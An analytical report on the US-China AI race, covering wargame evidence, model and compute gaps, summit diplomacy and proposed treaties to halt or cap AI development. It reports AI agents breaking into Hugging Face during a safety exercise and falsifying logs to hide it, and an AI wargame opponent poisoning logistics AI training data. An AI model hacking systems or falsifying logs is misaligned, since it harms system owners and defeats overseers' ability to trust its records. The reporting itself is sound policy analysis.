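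Neither result is a reliable forecast of what Washington or Beijing would do, because the models have no country to lose and have learned from what people write about nuclear war, including fiction and strategic theory. The games show how particular models respond to particular instructions. This matters to governments mainly if they take advice from such models in a crisis, since a model told to win may recommend steps it would otherwise avoid.

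Models can still be useful as inventive opponents for human players. In *Red Kraken*, a cyber wargame by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, an AI agent played China against an American team. It first disrupted the contractors that supply the US military. As the Americans spread their defences widely, it began targeting the training data and inputs of undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo. A lagging state might likewise corrupt the leader's AI instead of destroying its data centres, and the leader might take longer to notice.

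### How much weight the evidence can bear

The laboratory studies can identify causes because the experimenter changes one condition at a time and compares hundreds of decisions. But their participants were mostly students who stood to win about $30, knew the exact odds and had no population to protect. Tingley thinks experienced leaders would respond at least as strongly to a longer future, but nobody has tested officials in these games.

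Wargames use more suitable players than laboratory experiments do, but their method is less reliable. League and Dawson note that most games described as analytic have no control groups and too few runs to separate a pattern from chance. They add that games push players towards action, because people who have come to play want to act. Real governments often wait, as the Johnson administration did before China's first nuclear test. Wargames may therefore overstate how often a state would attack. Laboratory games may overstate it too, because players lose little by fighting.

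The laboratory and wargame results match most clearly on the effect of a lasting prize. When McBride and Skaperdas made the winner's advantage more durable, their participants fought more. In RAND's games, players who expected AGI to bring a durable advantage recommended more aggressive measures. The laboratory results provide causal evidence, which RAND's games do not, but the games suggest that people with relevant expertise reason similarly about AI.

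The experiments and wargames also partly agree that people are more willing to settle when both sides stand to lose more. Abbink and colleagues found this when fighting was expensive, and RAND's players who took the dangers of AI seriously were more willing to seek an understanding with China. Nobody has yet tested how a declining player chooses between a rival's permanent victory and a disaster that would ruin both.

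The laboratory games also leave out the uncertainty that occupied RAND's players most. Laboratory participants knew how far power would shift and when, whereas RAND's players had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company had really built AGI. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether such a system would bring a lasting advantage, because their advice depended on the answer.

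## What the US-China competition shows so far

Participants in the laboratory games knew how strong their opponent was and when the balance would shift, while American and Chinese officials have to estimate both. By December 2026 the United States had many times China's computing power, but its best models were only about half a year ahead of the best Chinese ones.

### How far Chinese models lag

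Researchers usually measure the gap as the number of months since an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are a rough guide to China's progress because most leading Chinese companies release their best models in this form. The latest estimate for the two countries comes from *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

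| Period | Source | Models | Months behind the best American or closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Most of 2025 | NDTV | Best open-weight models | 6 to 10 |
| Since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | 4 on average |
| May 2026 | The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| July 2026 | NDTV | Best open-weight models | 4 to 7 |
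| December 2026 | ChinaTalk | Best Chinese models | 6 to 7 |

The US-China gap in AI has widened and narrowed over time, whereas it should have grown each year if a lead in AI reinforced itself. According to the British figures, it was smaller in mid-2026 than in 2025. CAISI reported a widening gap in May, but The Decoder noted that the agency probably has a political agenda and that an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap.

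Rankings changed quickly in the second half of 2026. In July, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By December no Chinese model was in the top ten, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* by the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026). The highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 65.

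Part of this fall came from Artificial Analysis making its index harder in late October. The same Kimi model would have ranked fourth under the old version. 祁 thinks the new tests exposed a real weakness, because they give more weight to long independent work and difficult engineering than to answering questions. A July study found a similar weakness in cyberattack skills, with Kimi K3 scoring 32.2% and the top American models averaging 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Yet *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record, so each side can cite results that support its own view.

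The gap may now be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in late November that the gap could reach nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to foreign chips and to the outputs of American models. 祁 expects that AI that improves itself will also favour the United States. Nine months would still be within the range Epoch AI has measured since 2023, so a gap of that size would not prove that the lead has begun to grow by itself.

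### A much larger gap in computing power

Analysts often count computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which must therefore hold nearly 1.2 million. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

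China has enough electricity but too few good chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese data centre with the same power supply could do only 40% as much work. It adds that Epoch AI does not expect the gap to close this decade.

The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei can get from Chinese factories, and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. The two advantages multiply, so with domestic memory alone Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times that much memory, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

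Estimates of China's total computing power are much less certain. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reported two independent estimates, one based on the chips China could have bought, smuggled, made or rented, and the other on what its AI models would need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk claims only that the number is right to within a factor of ten. A later study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million and forecast 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. IFP also estimated that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for training AI.

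Half a year is a shorter lead than one might expect from a 16-fold advantage in computing power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, a developer with a sixteenth of its rival's computing power would be two to two and a half years behind. The comparison is rough, because several American companies share the American total, but it suggests that Chinese companies have other ways to keep up.

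### Riding in the leader's slipstream

ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to face less wind. The Chinese companies can use methods that American companies have already shown to work, buy similar training material more cheaply, read published research and perhaps benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States instead of 6 to 7.

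Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most disputed of these methods. On September 8, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using it on a large scale to extract capabilities from American models. Beijing calls such accusations unfounded, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). American companies have since made their models harder to copy, partly by hiding more of their reasoning.

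Chinese companies also use American chips that they cannot legally import. Smugglers bring some into China. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with helping to send restricted chips there, and he has pleaded not guilty. Other companies rent chips in foreign data centres. IFP estimates that renting gives China about 1 million H100-equivalents this year and will give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027, which would be almost a third of its total. A White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. The Chinese government disputed this, and Moonshot did not respond.

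Because China depends on American progress, a slowdown in the United States could slow China too. Suppose that following American companies puts China six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, and that American companies start keeping each new model private for six months longer while they test it. Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the order of the two countries might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without losing its lead, and might not need an agreement with China first. In its view, limits on American computing power would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

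This conclusion is less certain for a long pause. ChinaTalk itself estimates that Chinese companies could reach today's American level on their own in just over a year. After that, American restraint would no longer hold them back.

### What each side expects from export controls

The United States has restricted exports of its most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed the rules by agreeing to consider licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind the best. China has ordered few of them. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule. The rule may already be having an effect. Tom's Hardware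 cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

These controls have encouraged Americans to treat the size of the lead as something their government can choose. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and so would benefit from stricter rules, argues that action against smuggling and distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the largest possible lead so that American companies have room to slow down. But nobody can say when the lead would be large enough, as Qian found in Washington. Qian thinks that Americans who worry about China often mistake its ambitions for achievements, and that this anxiety could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

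To Beijing, controls with no stated end point look like an attempt to keep China behind permanently. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Huawei now says a chip for training AI models will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, calls the result a technological security dilemma, in which American restrictions speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency and Chinese progress then persuades Washington that it needs stronger restrictions.

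On October 16, three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases, and the ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

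The draft is too new to have had much effect, but it means American officials can no longer assume that China will keep publishing its best work. Chinese officials evidently consider some of their AI worth guarding, although the country's best models have been free to download. If both countries guard their methods, China will lose more, since it currently learns more from the United States than the United States learns from it.

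### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

The figures on computing power support Rendall and colleagues' doubt that China is trying to reach ASI first. A government that expected the first ASI to decide the balance of power would probably buy every advanced chip it could and concentrate them in one project, but China has ordered few H200s. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this was because China wants to build its own chips, which he said were probably "many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A state that believed it had only a few years to win would probably not accept such a delay.

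The behaviour of Chinese companies also fits poorly with a race for a monopoly. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that most of them give away their best models, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Official policy has focused on putting AI to use. The "AI Plus" plan that the Chinese cabinet issued in August 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, but none for reaching AGI or ASI.

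There is also evidence on the other side. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said the company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named ASI as the ultimate aim. Chinese developers, like American ones, say their models already speed up their own research. At least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese military have tried to get advanced Nvidia chips. The low number of H200 orders is weaker evidence than it looks, since Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad until November.

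China seems determined not to fall far behind, but there is no good evidence of a state project to reach ASI first. A secret project is possible, but it would need either a large share of China's scarce chips or a method that needs very few. Following closely is a sensible strategy for a country with a sixteenth of the US's computing power, whether or not its leaders believe in a decisive strategic advantage. Their behaviour so far is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if following stopped working.

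### From Geneva to the Washington summit

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

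Trump and Xi discussed the subject again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China confirmed afterwards that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Liu (2026), writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that Washington and Beijing meant different things by "stability". Washington presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for relations between the two powers.

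Xi came to Washington in late September. The White House fact sheet published afterwards, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), contains the main American text on AI. As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed both and said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

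Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that one trigger might be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. VOA cites a Reuters report of a break-in outside China, in which nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it.

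An incident channel could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Triolo said that for this to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The channel would not reassure a state that feared a rival's success, because a safe American ASI would never trigger it.

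### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military AI.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA reported that this understanding was not in any written statement released after the talks. It goes further than the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it has a weaker basis because it rests on an American official's interview, while both governments put the Lima commitment in writing.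 Trump and Xi also issued a written declaration with Russian President Vladimir Putin, which reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

The wording is also broad enough that a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in seconds would count as involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions must stay with humans.

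None of these agreements limits how powerful either country's AI may become, how much computing power its companies may use or how fast they may work. None provides for inspections or penalties. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and that the United States must stay ahead.

Trump's own remarks have been less consistent. In September he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and would not open its technology to China. In November he said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations. He also ruled out any rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

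### How each side talks about winning

Trump has described the AI contest as winner-take-all several times. He said on September 13 that "whoever wins AI, wins", and repeated the claim in November, the day after he met Xi. The White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race". It is unclear from this language what the winner would do to the loser, and Trump has not threatened China with domination. But he told reporters in September that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was "leading China by a lot", which suggests that he sees Chinese calls for restraint as a tactic.

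Chinese officials and state media speak of sharing rather than winning. In July, for example, Xi spoke against a "solo performance" in AI, and a Beijing Review commentary warns against letting rivalry harden into "domination or permanent confrontation". According to Beijing Review's account of the September summit, the two leaders agreed to use their respective strengths rather than guard against each other. The same outlets are also proud of China's progress. Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

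These statements are weak evidence of what either side intends. A country that is behind gains from sharing and from a general slowdown, so China would probably call for both whether or not it meant to dominate later. An American president gains votes, investment and looser regulation by promising to win. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, and one appeared in November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

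Qiushi's main readers are party officials, so the essay was probably not written to impress Americans. It could mean that some people in the party fear a disaster as well as defeat, which would lower China's "enmity", as the race models use the term. But it is only one essay and does not commit the government to anything.

Both governments have rejected warnings from American companies. When Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, Trump dismissed talk of existential danger as "a hoax", and Beijing called the essay "fearmongering". Chinese officials already distrusted Amodei, who supports stricter chip controls, so their reaction may reflect that distrust more than their view of the danger.

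### What publics and experts want

Americans surveyed are much less eager to race than their government. In a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. About four in five also said it was important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries.

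People can hold both of these views if they assume that the United States can be careful and stay ahead, and the surveys did not require them to choose. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether people would accept a rule that let China take the lead, or how large a risk of disaster they would accept to prevent that. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, reported in October 2025 that 64% of American adults thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. That result also doesn't account for what a rival might do in the meantime.

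Comparable surveys from China are scarce. In a 2024 poll by the research company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Optimism about AI products is a poor guide to opinions about ASI, and public opinion influences policy less directly in China than in the United States.

AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. The 2023 survey of 2,778 of them asked what pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Since that assumption removed the fear of a rival getting ahead, many who chose a faster pace must have had other reasons, such as the expected benefits, and an agreement with China would not change their minds. But the researchers answered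 before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, and may think differently now.

### Which predictions the record fits

The record does not yet fit the prediction that a small lead will grow by itself into dominance. American models have been ahead for more than three years without widening their lead. The strongest version of the prediction applies only once AI does most AI research, so the record from 2023 to 2025 is not a test of it. A gap that passed 14 months in 2027 and kept growing even though Chinese companies had more chips would be much better evidence for it.

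Most race models assume that each side's capability develops independently. In practice, China's progress depends partly on America's. This matters for *Strategic Preemption*, in which a state gains nothing by holding back because its rival's system is just as dangerous. If American restraint also slows China, it reduces the danger from both countries' systems, at least for a year or so. Chinese restraint has no similar effect, so the United States is best placed to slow the race.

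American politics fits the race models in one respect. When Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States must not slow itself down with excessive regulation. The 2013 model predicts this reaction to a close rival. It also predicts that a leader will take more care when its lead is larger, and Amodei reasons the same way about how much time American companies can spend on safety. Trump, however, claimed a lead of at least a year in September, twice what most measurements show, and still refused to slow down. He thinks the danger is a hoax, so he has no reason to use a lead of any size to improve safety.

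US-China diplomacy on AI fits bargaining theory fairly well. The two governments have reached agreements where neither has to give up any power, such as on nuclear launch decisions and accident warnings, but none about the lead itself. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a council panel that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation, VOA reported. A state that believes it can catch up has little reason to accept permanent inferiority, and a leader that expects to win has little reason to make concessions for an agreement.

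No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI programme to stop it from gaining an advantage. The theory predicts this both when power shifts slowly and the laggard can still follow, and when the attacker would lose too much by attacking. The record so far does not show which explanation is correct. They could be told apart if Chinese companies lost access to foreign chips and American models while American AI visibly sped up its own development, because China would then have to decide whether to accept a gap it could no longer close.

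## Agreements meant to prevent any winner

If the United States began to gain a permanent lead in AI, China could submit, attack, or seek an agreement that prevented either country from winning. Writers on AI have proposed three kinds of agreement. The two countries could halt work on ASI together, develop AI under the same limits, or threaten to sabotage each other's bids for dominance.

Any such agreement has to pass three tests:

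1. Each state must prefer it to the best it could get without it.
2. It must still hold if the balance of power shifts.
3. Each state must be able to see cheating early enough to respond.

The 1922 naval treaty met all these conditions until Japan's aims changed. The Baruch Plan never met the preference condition, because Stalin expected to have his own bomb within a few years.

### Slowing down alone

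A state or company can also slow down without an agreement. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making AI do what people intend). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company is continuing smaller-scale research.

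The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. A small effect is expected when other companies keep working. Anthropic may still find the delay worthwhile because its next model would get six more weeks of preparation.

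A whole country could gain more time by pausing. The most detailed estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building ASI with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the United States and China might last a couple of years before companies elsewhere did.

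The six-month estimate roughly matches the American lead, so it assumes that Chinese companies would progress just as fast without new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk's estimate of just over a year accounts for their reliance on those models and is probably more accurate. Both periods are short compared with the decades that MIRI thinks safety research may need.

### A halt that both states could check

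The MIRI draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops all progress towards ASI until researchers can show that it is safe. It is the most complete text of its kind, but the idea is older. *A Narrow Path*, which Katzke and Futerman cite, proposed a moratorium in 2024. Late in 2025, tens of thousands of people, many of them researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban.

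The draft would ban any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations (single calculations such as a multiplication) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Companies could keep using their existing models but could give them only a limited amount of further training.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the world's AI chips are. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored building. At full speed, 16 such chips would take two years to reach the banned level. Investigators would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and spying. New chips are easier to track, because a handful of factories make nearly all of the advanced ones and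 inspectors could count them as they leave.

Limits on chips are not enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after 4.2 years a training run of 10²² operations would match one of 10²⁴ operations today. Another analysis from MIRI suggests that the computing power needed to catch up with an existing model may fall 60-fold a year, which would shorten the time to little more than one year.

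Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, define the "enforcement breaking point" as the point at which a training run becomes too small to police. The concept is useful for comparing proposals, because a treaty that works well today could become unenforceable without anyone breaking it. They also find that existing proposals focus more on keeping known chips under control than on finding chips that never were.

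The MIRI draft would therefore restrict research as well. Each side might place auditors inside the other's AI companies, as American regulators keep two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. In a post on cheating, MIRI guesses that removing the 500 most important researchers would slow algorithmic progress to about a third of its present rate, which would stretch the 4.2 years to nearly 13. But the post dates from 2025 and assumes that people still do most of the research, and watching those 500 people would be of little use once AI can replace them.

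Chip restrictions would do little to limit research. According to the same post, an early study found that researchers had developed and tested about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Inspectors could still make it harder to test new methods at scale by requiring every run above 10²² operations to use only approved techniques.

### How much a cheater could hide

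MIRI guesses in its post that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go unmonitored worldwide, and that the number would fall as chips wore out. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a rival plan by the AI Futures Project, reports an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, as the Institute for Progress estimated, the untraced 1.5% would be 69,000.

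The table shows how long hidden chips would need to complete a single training run if they worked at full speed. Real runs are slower, perhaps by half.

| H100-equivalents | Run at the banned level (10²⁴ operations) | Run 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 16, the largest unmonitored cluster | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 10,000, MIRI's low guess | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 69,000, 1.5% of China's estimated stock | 4 hours | 5.6 months |
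| 500,000, MIRI's high guess | 34 minutes | 23 days |

Even under the low guess, a cheater could exceed the limit many times over, but nobody knows how much training it would take to gain dominance. A cheater would also need chips for experiments and for running the finished AI. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

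That calculation is uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about secret projects, and critics ask why such a project would need a decade if it could use every other laboratory's published research. How reliable inspections must be depends on how long a secret project would take. If inspectors have a 20% chance each year of discovering a secret project, one that needs ten years has an 11% chance of finishing undetected, and one that needs two years has a 64% chance.

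Larger sites are also harder to hide. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 500,000 of them in one place would use up to 350 megawatts before cooling. A cheater could instead scatter them among many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that new methods could allow very large training runs on such scattered hardware, and recommends that regulators prepare to detect them.

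Checking the chips that states do declare looks more manageable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years. They would install special-purpose monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust to run checks without revealing secrets. The paper judges verification much less likely to work for AI inside weapons, because few armed forces would let a rival examine them. A halt would therefore leave most military uses of existing AI unchecked.

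### Would either state accept a halt?

A halt would benefit China more than the United States, because China is behind in the race and a halt would remove the danger that America wins. Scher and colleagues concede that the draft agreement gives up the American technological lead. They argue that a government facing even a 10% chance of human extinction should accept this, but they wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to do so. Trump is still not worried enough.

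China might object too. Under the draft, American companies could keep using their best existing models, while Chinese companies could not legally exceed the training limit to match them. The halt would keep the American lead from growing, but would also preserve it. China would find this easier to accept if the United States shared those models, or if the halt began when the two countries were nearly equal in ability.

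The draft does better on shifts in power. Neither state has to destroy anything it would need to resume the race, so if the treaty collapsed, each would return to roughly the position it held before. The drawback is a short breakout time, the time between a state's decision to cheat openly and its success. Scher and colleagues note that if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Because the draft lets chips keep running in monitored buildings, other states would have much less time to react. Scher and colleagues left the chips in place because a harsher treaty would be even harder to sign.

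The United States and China would sit on an executive council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical staff. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, relied more on a central authority. Vetoes make it easier for rivals to join, but they could weaken enforcement. Because the council also approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites, a state could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The other state would then have to rely on its own spies and treat the refusal as evidence of a violation.

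Other countries could also build ASI while the two leaders held back. MIRI answers that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could stop them even if some countries didn't sign. This is plausible while few places can make such chips, but becomes less so as algorithms improve.

### Equal limits instead of a halt

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends slowing AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Under its Plan A, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres that both can inspect. They set a common limit on how capable AI may become and raise it at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it when AI matches the best human experts, and use that AI to work on safety.

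Astral Codex Ten argues that China would agree because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. It is harder to explain why the United States would agree. Suppose that, for either state, winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a disaster −D. A race has a 10% chance of ending in disaster before either state wins. If it doesn't, the leader has an 80% chance of winning and the laggard 20%. The expected value of racing is then 0.72 − 0.1D for the leader and 0.18 − 0.1D for the laggard. The table shows when each would prefer an agreement that avoids the disaster and divides the prize.

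| Leader's and laggard's shares | Leader accepts | Laggard accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | If D is above 2.2 | Always |
| 75 and 25 | Always | Always |
| 90 and 10 | If the division lasts | If D is above 0.8 |

A leader will accept a tie only if it fears disaster much more than it wants victory. A laggard offered very little will prefer to race. Both sides can accept a division that matches their chances of winning a race, but only if they agree on those chances. If the laggard thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, it will refuse a 25% share unless D is above 1.1. China's belief that it can still catch up therefore makes it harder to bargain with than its present position suggests.

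Negotiators cannot divide victory itself, so they would have to divide something countable, most obviously computing power. The United States has an estimated 16 times as much computing power for training as China, so equality at China's level would mean switching off 94% of the American total. Equality at the American level would mean letting China acquire a vast number of chips. Chinese factories cannot make them soon, so Washington would have to supply them. American companies that support export controls would strongly resist this. Anthropic, for instance, argues that democracies must lead and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

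Freezing the present ratio of computing power would be easy for the United States to accept and very hard for China. Japan resented a naval ratio of 60%, and a ratio of 16 to 1 would limit China to about 6% of the American level. It would also oblige China to accept permanently a shortage that Beijing expects to overcome. American officials might fear that China would overtake the United States if it had equal computing power, though this seems less likely while Chinese companies still rely on following American ones.

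No higher authority can set a fair ratio for the two countries. If they set it by consensus, as on MIRI's council, whichever state likes the first number can block every revision, so both will bargain hard over that number. One solution is to agree on a schedule at the start. If the ratio halved every two years, it would fall from 16 to 1 to equality in eight years. According to bargaining theory on gradual shifts in power, small steps give neither side a strong reason to leave the agreement at any one moment. The leader would still have to believe that the laggard would stop at equality.

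Plan A avoids this bargaining by capping what AI can do instead of how much computing power each country has. But the country with more chips can run more copies of an equally capable AI, so equal capabilities could still lead to the economic dominance they were meant to prevent. In the plan's own example, if the American economy grew 150% a year and the Chinese economy grew 100% a year, the ratio between them would grow by a factor of nine in ten years. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

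Hiding chips also gives a larger advantage to the country that starts with more. If each side hid 1.5% of its total computing power and the 16-to-1 ratio held for all computing power, the United States would have about 1.1 million hidden H100-equivalents and China about 69,000. Equally effective inspections in both countries would therefore leave China far more exposed to cheating.

A ceiling that stays in place too long may also fail. Astral Codex Ten notes that New START, the last American-Russian treaty on nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did not last long either. It concludes that the two countries in an AI agreement should aim to get what they want from it within a decade or two. More efficient training also limits how long an agreement can last. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant asked what would keep the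 deal stable if researchers found an algorithm so efficient that either government could secretly run ASI. The deal would then hold only if each government feared ASI enough to refrain on its own, which is a much higher standard than an agreement with inspections requires.

### Threats instead of limits

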